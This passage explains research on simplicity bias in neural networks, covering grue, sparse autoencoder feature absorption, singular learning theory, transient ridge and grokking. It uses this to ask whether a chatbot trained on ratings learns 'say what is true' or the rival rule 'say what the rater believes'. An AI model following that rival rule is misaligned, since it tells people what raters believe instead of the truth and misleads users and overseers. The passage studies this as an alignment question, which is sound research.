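Which of the two rules is shorter depends on the language they are written in. In English, the rival rule, "say what the rater believes", has 11 more characters than the plain rule, "say what is true". At eight bits per character, it is 88 bits longer, and the two rules break even at about 470 ratings instead of 2,600. The rival is this short because English already has words for raters and beliefs. In a language without them, one might have to spell out how people form beliefs. If that took 10,000 bits, the plain rule would keep its advantage until about 51,500 ratings. In a language with one short word for what raters believe and none for truth, "true" would become "what raters would believe if they made no mistakes". The rival would then be both shorter and more accurate, so the plain rule would never have the advantage.

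Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue" is the classic form of this problem. An object is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", because a green object is grue if examined before then and bleen otherwise. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after the date, and description length favours whichever hypothesis is shorter in the language used.

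For general-purpose programming languages, the choice of language has a limited effect on a hypothesis's length. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so switching languages can add at most the translator's length to any hypothesis. This is a fixed number of bits, and it matters less as data accumulate, provided the data keep separating the hypotheses. In the chatbot example, each extra bit on the rival rule postpones the break-even point by only about five ratings. But the translator can be arbitrarily long, so with a fixed dataset the choice of language can still decide which hypothesis is preferred. More data also don't help while the hypotheses agree on every case observed, as "green" and "grue" do until the date arrives. The preference then depends only on the difference in length, which comes entirely from the language.

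Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to give up on an objective measure of simplicity for single hypotheses. The VC dimension of a class, by contrast, depends only on which labellings its members produce, so it doesn't change when they are described differently. Norton's more radical view, as Sterkenburg reports it, is that when a preference for simplicity works, it is because someone has chosen a language and an ordering of hypotheses that match the facts of the domain, and those facts justify the preference.

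Nobody gives a trained network a language for measuring simplicity, but its architecture, starting weights and training procedure make some functions easier to learn than others, and these need not be the ones that are short to describe in English. Earlier training can also change which functions are easy to learn. The contested claim in *What Values May an AI Learn?* that the rival rule is about as simple as honesty depends on how easily the network can learn each one.

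## What counts as simple for a neural network?

A network contains no written rule whose length one could count, so researchers have to measure simplicity in other ways. Counting the weights works badly. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new cases had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. Five other measures are in use:

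| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Description length of the function | How many bits it takes to state which output goes with which input |
| Weight norm | The overall size of the weights, for instance the sum of their squares |
| Local learning coefficient | How tightly the data pin down the weights near a solution (lower means more nearby settings work almost as well) |
| Order of learning | How early in training the network's outputs match the function |
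| Distance from the starting weights | How far training has moved the weights |

Description length doesn't depend on how the network does the computation. No program can find the shortest description in general, so researchers compress the list of outputs, as a zip program compresses a file, and use the compressed size instead.

The local learning coefficient takes more explaining. Around any solution there is some volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ worse. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does this volume, roughly as

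$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{q}$$

and the exponent $q$ is the coefficient. If there is only one weight and the loss rises with the square of its displacement, the acceptable range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $q=1/2$. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the valley has a flatter floor and $q=1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. (In the free energy formula, this coefficient is the measure of complexity.)

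Rescaling a network's weights can change some of these measures without changing others. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights going into one such unit by ten and divide those going out by ten, the network computes the same function. Its description length and learning coefficient stay the same, but its weight norm and distance from the starting weights change.

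The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ from the discussion of VC dimension can have a long description but a small learning coefficient. Fitting the labels of a large sample may take an $\alpha$ with hundreds of digits, but $\alpha$ is the only weight, so the coefficient is at most 1/2. The coefficient measures how fast the valley narrows, not how narrow it was to begin with.

Distance depends on where training starts. A model that already conjugates English verbs correctly, including irregular forms such as "went", can keep doing so without moving from its starting point, so the distance is zero even though describing this behavior takes a rule and a long list of exceptions.

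### An inbuilt Occam's razor

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to prefer simpler functions, or to learn them first. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures this bias to help explain why networks with far more weights than training cases work, when they could fit the same data in countless ways that would be useless on new cases.

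The researchers chose a task small enough to analyse in detail. Each input consists of seven yes-or-no values, which gives 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns a yes or a no to each. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function with description length $K$ fell roughly in proportion to $2^{-K}$, the weighting used in Solomonoff's theory.

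To test whether the bias toward simple functions is what makes networks generalize, the researchers weakened it. They used networks with tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, because larger random starting weights make complicated functions more common in these networks. (With ReLU units, the size of the starting weights hardly affects how common complicated functions are.) They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other half. When the target function was simple, networks with small starting weights made far fewer mistakes than networks with weights eight times as large, but both did badly when the target was very complicated.

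The exact strength of the bias matters because the number of functions with description length $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. A bias of $2^{-K}$ cancels this growth, so a random network with small weights is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With the larger weights, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions outnumber simple ones by so much that the network nearly always computed a complicated one.

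Mingard and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training from the random networks alone. If $P(K)$ is the chance that a random network has complexity $K$, and $\varepsilon(K)$ is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity, then after $m$ training cases

$$P(K\mid S)\;\propto\;P(K)\,\big(1-\varepsilon(K)\big)^m$$

where $S$ is the training set. This is Bayes' rule with random weights supplying the prior, and the likelihood has the same form as in the argument from counting hypotheses. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks for several targets and training set sizes. On two standard sets of images, larger starting weights also led to more mistakes, although the researchers couldn't calculate the prediction there.

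All the functions in this comparison fit the training data perfectly, so the experiment shows which functions networks prefer when accuracy is equal, but not whether they would give up accuracy for simplicity. In the chatbot example, the rival rule and the plain rule with memorized exceptions both have perfect training scores. A simplicity bias favours the rival, because its extra 500 bits are far fewer than the list of exceptions takes. The bias therefore helps keep the plain rule only while the network is still getting the exceptions wrong.

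### What random networks can't show

People often summarize results like these as "neural networks prefer simple functions", which can mean that any particular simple function is likelier than any particular complicated one, or that a random network will probably compute a simple function. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Suppose the probability of a given $K$-bit function were proportional to $2^{-K/2}$. A given 20-bit function would then be about a trillion times as likely as a given 100-bit function. But there would be $2^{80}$ times as many 100-bit functions, so the network would be about a trillion times as likely to compute one of those.

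Mingard and colleagues rely on an earlier comparison to extend their argument from random networks to trained ones. It found that gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. If that holds generally, any simplicity in trained networks comes mostly from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. Showing that trained networks are simple in the first place takes separate evidence.

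Mingard and colleagues also recorded each function as soon as the network got every training case right, whereas developers often train for much longer. The researchers expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training procedure adds. The results are even weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because a chatbot's weights are already far from random before it starts learning from ratings.

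### The constant answer comes first

Evidence from the course of training doesn't depend on this chain of inferences. The shortest function gives the same output for every input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) that networks tend to learn the best such output before anything else. With squared error as the loss, that output is the average of the labels. If 60 percent of the ratings in the training data were approvals, a network learning to predict ratings would at first predict a 60 percent chance of approval for every answer it saw.

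In one study, neural networks learned which labels apply to each item in a hierarchy where, for example, dogs and cats are both animals. Image-recognition networks and simpler linear networks both moved towards the average output first, whatever the input, and only then began to tell the items apart. People trained on the task for three days showed the same pattern early on in how often they correctly rejected wrong labels. The resemblance is qualitative, and people may well learn this way for different reasons.

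For linear networks with two layers, the reason is visible in the mathematics. The solution divides into components, each of which grows along an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t)=\frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the size of the component at time $t$, $a_0$ is its size at the start, $d$ measures how much the inputs vary along it, $s$ measures how strongly it links inputs to labels, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Doubling $s$ roughly halves the time needed to learn the component. Most networks have bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that a layer adds regardless of the input. Every training example can change a bias term, but a weight that responds to one item changes only when the network trains on that item. This raises $s$ for the constant component, and Rubruck and colleagues prove that on symmetric tasks like theirs the network learns the constant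 component fastest.

Without bias terms, the linear networks no longer learned the constant answer first, although it was as short to state as before. The order of learning therefore did not match description length. When the inputs resemble one another, networks without bias terms can still learn the constant answer first, because the part that the inputs share acts like a bias term.

### Ignoring a more accurate feature

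*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a network sometimes keeps a simple rule when a more accurate one is available. The paper uses datasets in which each of 50 features can predict the label. The simple feature needs one threshold, with positive cases above it and negative cases below. Along each complicated feature, the two labels alternate in bands, so a rule needs several thresholds.

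When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all 49 complicated features did not change how well the networks separated positive from negative cases, but after the simple feature was scrambled they did no better than guessing. The result was the same with 249 complicated features. In an image version, each picture showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

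The competing rules so far have again been equally accurate. The researchers then made the simple feature uninformative in a tenth of the cases, so that a rule using it alone could be right at most 95 percent of the time. The complicated features, with seven bands each, still predicted every label. Networks trained on the complicated features alone got all the test cases right. When the noisy simple feature was included, they got only 94.0 to 94.9 percent right, and scrambling the complicated features had almost no effect, as before. Trying many combinations of training settings, including weight decay, didn't help.

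The simple feature gives a plain rule with 5 percent exceptions, and any one of the complicated features gives a rival rule that predicts the exceptions too. The networks kept the plain rule, but they also got 98.4 to 99.9 percent of the training cases right, so they had presumably memorized most of the exceptions. The rival rule would have had the shorter total description, because it needs only six thresholds instead of one, while the plain rule needs about 2,860 bits to list its 500 exceptions among 10,000 cases.

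Whether a network ignores a complicated feature seems to depend on how well a simpler one predicts the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes a network trained to name the object in a photograph with a digit beside it. The digit ruled out only some of the labels. During training, for example, a 1 appeared only with cars and cats. The network used the digit to narrow the options to two and the photograph to choose between them. When tested on new combinations, it classified 99 percent of dogs with a 1 beside them as cats. It had learned a good deal about the photographs, but only what it needed to choose between the two options each digit left.

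Both studies used artificial data in which the simple feature is unusually clean, as Du acknowledges. They show that a network can keep a simple rule when it could learn a better one, but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

### Tasks where the bias hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) treated the simplicity bias as a design choice in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* A network's activation function determines how each unit responds to its input, and ReLU is the usual choice. For each of more than 20 datasets, the researchers searched for the activation function that gave the best results on held-out data, then trained new networks with it. They measured complexity by how much a network's output moves up and down along a straight line between two training inputs.

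The search barely improved image classification, and it often produced activation functions close to those already in wide use. The gains were larger on other tasks. When networks had to predict a digit as a quantity instead of choosing among ten categories, the new activation functions raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complicated functions. Networks often do worse than decision trees on spreadsheet-style data, but with the new activation functions they matched decision trees on 16 such datasets.

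Modular addition is the clearest case of a rule that is short but hard to learn. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 27, which anyone who can do long division understands. Networks with the new activation function found by the search learned it about ten times sooner than ReLU networks did. That function looks like a sine wave, which suits a task whose answers repeat. On this task, the bias of ReLU networks slows learning and doesn't favor what people would call simple.

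Teney and colleagues also repeated the test with digits and photographs. ReLU networks relied on the digits alone. Networks with a different activation function relied more on the photographs, but with enough training they still ended up relying mostly on the digits, so the activation function is only part of the explanation. The networks were also small, and the search selected for accuracy, so it may have changed more than complexity. On one set of images, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy.

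These results count against treating simplicity bias as a law of learning. They are compatible with Mingard and colleagues' account, in which the bias comes from the architecture and helps when the target is also simple for that architecture. Changing the network can therefore change which rule counts as simple, and so may affect which concepts survive training.

### How a preference for fewer parts creates exceptions

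The pressure for simplicity can itself break up a simple concept. The best-studied example comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a language model's activations and rebuilds them from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual loss as

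$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{sparsity}(f(x))$$

where $x$ is the original set of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and $f(x)$ lists how strongly each latent is active. The second term penalizes using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake". An accurate account of "snake" would use both, but the autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to the "snake" latent and leave the general latent off for that word. It then rebuilds the activations just as accurately with one active latent instead of two. If the penalty sums the activity of all the latents, and the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. If the penalty counts active latents, it falls by half.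 The general latent now detects words that start with S except "snake", and it gains another exception for every S-word that has its own latent.

Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this effect feature absorption and measured it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. They used first letters because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the test finds words for which the main latent does not activate, although a probe can still read the first letter from the model's activations. If another latent supplies the missing direction, it has absorbed the feature. Absorption rates were higher in autoencoders with more latents and in those that used fewer at a time. This fits the explanation, since having more latents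 leaves room for more specific ones, and a stricter limit on how many can be active increases the benefit of switching off the general one.

The probe's success also shows that the language model still represents the first letter of "snake". The exception arises in the autoencoder's dictionary, so absorption isn't evidence that language models' own general concepts have such exceptions.

Later work supports the view that the training objective causes absorption. According to *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whenever concepts form a hierarchy, training can settle into a state where, for example, one latent responds only to border collies and another to all other breeds of dog. *C2R* (2026) attributes absorption to rewarding sparsity separately on each example, without accounting for whether the same latents are used across examples, and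 reports less absorption after adding a term that does. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) also reports less absorption in two language models, after disrupting the patterns of words that occur together in the training text.

A strong enough penalty can push the other way. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when it is cheaper to represent several related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by the general concept "fruit" alone. If $k$ specific concepts are active and each differs from the general one by an amount $\alpha$, dropping the differences adds $k\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error and saves $(k-1)\lambda$ in penalties. The general concept is therefore cheaper when

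$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and about 0.28 for ten. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the general concept absorbs the specific ones, while in Chanin and colleagues' case it no longer covers them.

In both cases the objective penalizes each latent in use, but not the length of the rule that a latent follows. "Starts with S" is shorter than "starts with S, except for snake and the other words that have their own latent", but the longer rule gives the autoencoder a smaller penalty.

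### Why a short phrase can be a complicated concept

The phrases "big ball" and "small ball" are about equally short, and people recognize the two things equally easily. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, argue that the big ball is harder for a network, because it has to combine more pixels to check that they all have the same colour. They measure a concept's complexity by the number of input variables that must occur together. In their analysis, small random changes to the input make the basic building block of such a concept vary by

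$$\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{n}-1$$

where $n$ is the number of variables, $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes and $\tau$ is the size of a change that would erase a variable's information. If $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 0.1, the variance is 0.33 for three variables and about 16 for thirty. A concept that combines many variables therefore gives a less consistent signal from one example to the next, which makes it harder to learn.

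A concept's complexity can also change as a network learns. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from a network trained to recognize everyday objects and scored each one by how early in the network's layers a probe could read it. Grass and sky colours were among the simplest features, and whiskers and insect legs among the most complicated. The simple features tended to appear earlier in training. The features that mattered most to the network's decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on, so they became simpler by this measure even though their descriptions in English stayed the same. The study covers only one network, and its measure can overstate a feature's complexity if an early layer holds the feature in a form the probe can't read.

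If a chatbot's concepts change in the same way, training could make "say what is true" simpler or more complicated than the competing phrase, even though the wording of both stays the same.

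## When during training does a more accurate solution replace a simpler one?

In the chatbot example, the rival rule overtook the plain rule at about 2,600 ratings, because the exceptions kept adding up while the length of both rules stayed the same. A similar calculation works for neural networks, although they contain no written rules. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same outputs. The theory measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient. (Most papers write the coefficient as $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ already stands for the strength of a penalty here, so it remains $q$.)

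### The free energy formula

A learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly starts by assigning some probability to every possible weight setting $w$. After $n$ samples, it has multiplied each probability by $e^{-nL(w)}$ and rescaled the results to add up to one. Here $L(w)$ is the average loss per sample, and the loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network with weights $w$ gave to the right answer.

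Now take one solution with loss $L$. A nearby setting whose loss is higher by $\varepsilon$ gets an extra factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so it hardly counts once $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/n$. What matters is therefore the volume of settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the solution's. By the definition of the coefficient, this volume shrinks in proportion to $n^{-q}$, and the weight of the whole neighbourhood is

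$$Z\;\propto\;e^{-nL}\times n^{-q}$$

The negative logarithm of $Z$ is called the free energy, a term from physics:

$$F\approx nL+q\log n$$

The learner puts most of its probability where $F$ is lowest. $F$ is in nats (about 1.44 bits each) because the logarithm is natural.

The formula resembles a two-part code, where $nL$ is the length of the encoded data and $q\log n$ is roughly the length of the encoded weights. Unlike the rival rule's 500 extra bits, the length of the encoded weights grows with the amount of data, because more data determine the weights more precisely. But it grows so slowly that, with enough data, any difference in loss outweighs it.

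Suppose a simpler solution has loss $L_s$ and coefficient $q_s$, and a more accurate one has a lower loss $L_a$ and a higher coefficient $q_a$. Comparing the two free energies shows that the learner prefers the simpler solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{q_a-q_s}{L_s-L_a}$$

This is the form in which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, state the crossover. With a gap of 50 between the coefficients and 0.01 between the losses, the right-hand side is 5,000, and the two solutions tie near 54,500 samples:

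| Samples | Extra loss of the simpler solution (nats) | Extra complexity of the accurate solution (nats) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simpler |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | more accurate |

The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from 100 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 samples around the crossover. The timing depends strongly on the loss gap. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the crossover would come at about 670,000 samples, roughly twelve times as many.

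For the chatbot, treating the 300 bad ratings as noise adds about 0.135 nats per rating to the plain rule's loss. At 10,000 ratings, a rival that predicts every rating could have a coefficient up to about 146 higher and still be preferred. Nobody has measured either rule's coefficient in a chatbot, so the actual difference is unknown.

The formula is an approximation for large $n$ and omits all terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$. One of these is a constant that depends on how narrow the valley around a solution is, and it can be large, as the sine curves with one finely tuned weight showed. If this constant added 100 nats to the accurate solution's penalty, the crossover in the table would move from 54,500 samples to about 65,500.

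Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to raise the worry that a model may not learn what its developers intend. A full specification of good behavior has many special cases, and a shortcut that satisfies most of them may be simpler. With too little data, training could settle on the shortcut even if the specification is flawless. More data helps in their example because the accurate solution is the one the developers want, unlike in the chatbot example, where more data hurts because the accurate solution repeats the raters' mistakes.

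### Transformers that generalize and then specialize

The clearest test of the crossover uses transformers that learn from worked examples in their input. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained such models on a family of small calculation tasks. Each task is defined by a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example consists of eight random inputs and an output, which is calculated by multiplying each input by the corresponding hidden number, summing the products and adding a little noise. The model sees 16 examples from the same task in sequence and has to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples.

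The researchers drew a long list of tasks at random and trained separate models on the first $M$ of them. $M$ ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further model got a new task for every sequence. A model can do well at this in two ways. Ridge regression works for any task and estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone:

$$\hat t=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs so far, $Y$ the outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. The result is close to the best fit to the examples, pulled slightly towards zero. The alternative is to memorize the $M$ training tasks and average them according to how well each one fits:

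$$\hat t=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m t_m,\qquad p_m\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-t_m^\top x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $t_m$ is the $m$-th training task and the inner sum adds up its squared errors on the examples so far. The gap between the two strategies is widest early in a sequence. Before the first example, ridge regression can only guess zero. A model that has memorized a single training task already knows every hidden number.

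On the training tasks, the memorizing strategy is always at least as accurate as ridge regression. But its advantage shrinks as the number of tasks $M$ grows, because a large enough random sample of tasks closely resembles the full range of possible tasks. Its complexity should also rise, since there is more to store. Both changes delay the switch from ridge regression to memorizing. The theory thus predicts that models trained on few tasks will memorize straight away, models trained on an intermediate number will use ridge regression first, and models trained on many will still be using it when training ends.

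The models were two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, and all started from the same random setting. They trained for 150,000 steps on 1,024 new sequences per step, without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. Because no sequence was repeated, the number of samples rose in step with training time. To see which strategy a model was following, the researchers tested it on new tasks, where ridge regression does well and memorizing does badly:

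| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Strategy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |

When models were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing strategy. The researchers call this transient ridge. With eight times as many tasks, the turning point came almost six times as late. With 362 or more tasks, the models approached ridge regression and stayed there.

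The models' predictions on a training task changed direction at about the same time. Carroll and colleagues compressed all the models' predictions throughout training into a few main directions of variation, the second of which roughly separated ridge regression from memorizing. The more tasks a model was trained on, the further its path bent towards ridge regression before turning away. This method can produce curved paths from pure noise, and the two directions in the main analysis captured only 27.5 percent of the variation. The researchers trust the bend because it matches the losses on new tasks.

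They also measured each model's complexity by estimating its local learning coefficient. They moved the weights at random near their final values, with a pull towards low loss, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. A larger rise means a higher coefficient. Among the models that ended up memorizing, the estimate increased with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where models began to go through ridge regression before memorizing. Below that number, the memorizing solution was both simpler and more accurate, so the theory gives no reason to expect a model to go through ridge regression first.

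The match was worse above 32 tasks, where the estimate levelled off even though storing more tasks should have kept raising it. The researchers suspect that these models had only partly learned the memorizing strategy. They also couldn't measure the memorizing solution for models that never reached it, or the coefficient of the ideal formulas, since the coefficient depends on the network that implements them. In estimates taken during training, complexity rose sharply near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate numbers of tasks, as expected if the model switched to a more complex solution, but the rise was weak or absent for the larger ones.

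### Predicting the switch with three parameters

Carroll and colleagues predicted the order of events but not their timing. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tried to predict the timing as well in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), using description length instead of the local learning coefficient. They used regression tasks like those above and two other settings.

In one of these, the model receives a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next. The general strategy is to count each colour so far and add one to every count. With eight colours, for example, four red balls in a row put the chance of another red at 5 in 12. The memorizing strategy works out which training urn the balls probably came from. In the remaining setting, the model receives a list of labelled items and must label a noisy copy of one of them. It can copy the label from the closest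 item in the list or recall the item's label from training.

For a model trained for $N$ steps on $M$ tasks, their formula for the log-odds of the memorizing strategy is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big(L_g-L_m\big)-\log 2\,\big(K_m^{\beta}-K_g^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $L_g$ and $L_m$ are the losses of the general and memorizing strategies on the training tasks, and $K_g$ and $K_m$ are their description lengths in bits. To estimate each length, the researchers wrote a program for the strategy, bundled it with any data it needs, such as a table of urns, compressed the bundle with four standard tools, and used the smallest result. The predicted output is a mixture of the two strategies' predictions, in which the memorizing strategy has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

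The three free parameters allow for ways in which a network differs from an ideal learner. $\gamma$ sets how much each step counts. $\alpha$ makes later steps count for less, in line with the observation that a network's loss falls ever more slowly as training goes on. $\beta$ adjusts how heavily complexity weighs. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_m^{\beta}-K_g^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\big(L_g-L_m\big)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

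If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training time needed. The penalty for complexity is fixed here, as it was for the chatbot's two rules, but it grows with $\log n$ in the free energy formula.

The researchers produced 72 maps of model behavior, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. For each map, they fitted the three parameters on 80 percent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and tested on the rest. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. It agreed with their labels 92 percent of the time, and its rank correlation with their predictions about the urns was 0.97. The predicted share for memorizing correlated with how close each transformer was to that strategy, at 0.98 or 0.99.

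The formula is accurate partly because most of the transformers closely followed one of the two strategies. Its parameters were needed mainly to place the boundary between them. Without $\alpha$, the predicted switch came much too fast, and without $\beta$, the formula penalized complexity far more than the transformers did. (Mingard and colleagues' penalty of about $2^{-K}$ applied to lists of outputs instead of programs.) The fitted penalty was also weaker for networks with wider layers, which fits the finding that these networks memorized more.

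The complexity measure failed in the labelling setting when each item consisted of 16 numbers instead of eight. With few items to learn, the two strategies were almost equally accurate and their compressed programs were about the same size, so the formula favored neither strategy strongly, but the transformers memorized. Apparently, transformers can store a few items more easily than they can learn to copy a label from elsewhere in their input. Wurgaft and colleagues then multiplied the length of the general strategy's program by five in the three affected maps. With this correction the formula fitted well, though it still underestimated the share of memorizing in some cases. Since they chose the correction after seeing the problem, the good fit on these maps is not independent support for the theory.

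### Grokking

Grokking reverses the order seen in the experiments so far, in which a model moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and similar tasks. The models first memorized the training examples and did badly on sums they had not seen. They began to solve the unseen sums long after they had got the training examples right. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of such a network and found that it had learned a general procedure for addition.

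Memorizing and adding fit the training examples equally well, so a difference in loss can't explain this change. The two solutions differ only in complexity, and the free energy formula favours the simpler one by a factor of $n^{q_m-q_g}$, where $q_m$ and $q_g$ measure the complexity of the memorizing and general solutions.

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study such cases for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program. They let the machine misread parts of its code and examine how much this changes its output. Two programs that always give the same answers can differ in how much misreading affects them, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one even though no data could tell them apart. Error correction puts an upper limit on a program's learning coefficient, although it usually makes the program longer. Simplicity in this sense therefore depends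 more on how well a program tolerates errors than on how short it is.

But if the general solution has the lower coefficient, the formula predicts it from the start and doesn't explain why networks memorize first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the terms missing from the formula could explain it. For example, suppose the memorizing solution has a coefficient 5 higher but begins with an advantage of 50 nats because its valley is wide. The general solution then takes over when $5\log n=50$, at about 22,000 samples. It is still unclear what $n$ should mean in a grokking experiment, where the network trains on the same few examples repeatedly.

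Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a more direct explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They think of the network as containing two competing circuits, or groups of weights that work together to produce an answer. One memorizes and the other generalizes. The memorizing circuit appears first because it is quicker to learn. A network lowers its loss by becoming more confident in the right answers, which takes larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The generalizing circuit is more efficient because it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Once it has formed, training can lower the combined penalty for loss and weight size by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit.

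The memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, but the general circuit doesn't. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of training examples. Suppose that, at the same confidence, the squared weights of the general circuit add up to 1,000 and those of the memorizing circuit add up to 2 per example. The general circuit is then more efficient only with more than 500 examples. The strength of the weight decay doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sums.

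This led to two predictions that Varma and colleagues confirmed. A network that has already learned to generalize should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. They called this ungrokking. Near the critical number, neither circuit has a clear advantage, so a network may improve late in training but only partly. Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, since it isn't obvious otherwise why a network should give up a working solution that still fits all its training data. (Wrong labels change the comparison, because the general circuit alone then no longer fits the training set.)

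*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking in a two-layer network trained without any regularization, so efficiency under weight decay can't fully explain grokking. The paper proposes that the network first fits the training data while its internal features hardly change, and only later learns the features that the task requires.

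In the explanations of both grokking and transient ridge, memorizing requires a more complex solution when there is more to memorize. Memorizing has no further benefit in arithmetic once the general solution is available, but in the regression experiments it still makes predictions on the training tasks more accurate. That is why the models trained on few enough tasks switched to memorizing and did not switch back.

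### Where training departs from the theory

A Bayesian learner compares all weight settings at once, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting and can't jump to a better solution elsewhere. Applying the free energy argument to training therefore relies on an analogy between the number of samples and the number of training steps, and no one has derived this link. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and cite the regression experiments as evidence that something similar happens in practice.

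The most direct conflict concerns the models that never leave ridge regression. For any finite number of tasks, memorizing is at least slightly more accurate, so in the free energy formula it must eventually win. Carroll and colleagues saw no sign of this from 362 tasks upwards and considered several reasons:

- The network may be too small to memorize that many tasks well. Storing 362 tasks takes only 2,896 numbers, against 2.65 million weights, but the network must also compare them all with the examples. Smaller networks did stop specializing at slightly lower numbers of tasks.
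- Training may have been too short. Yet the model with 256 tasks reached its turning point after 29,700 of 150,000 steps, so the turning points were not simply running up against the end of training.
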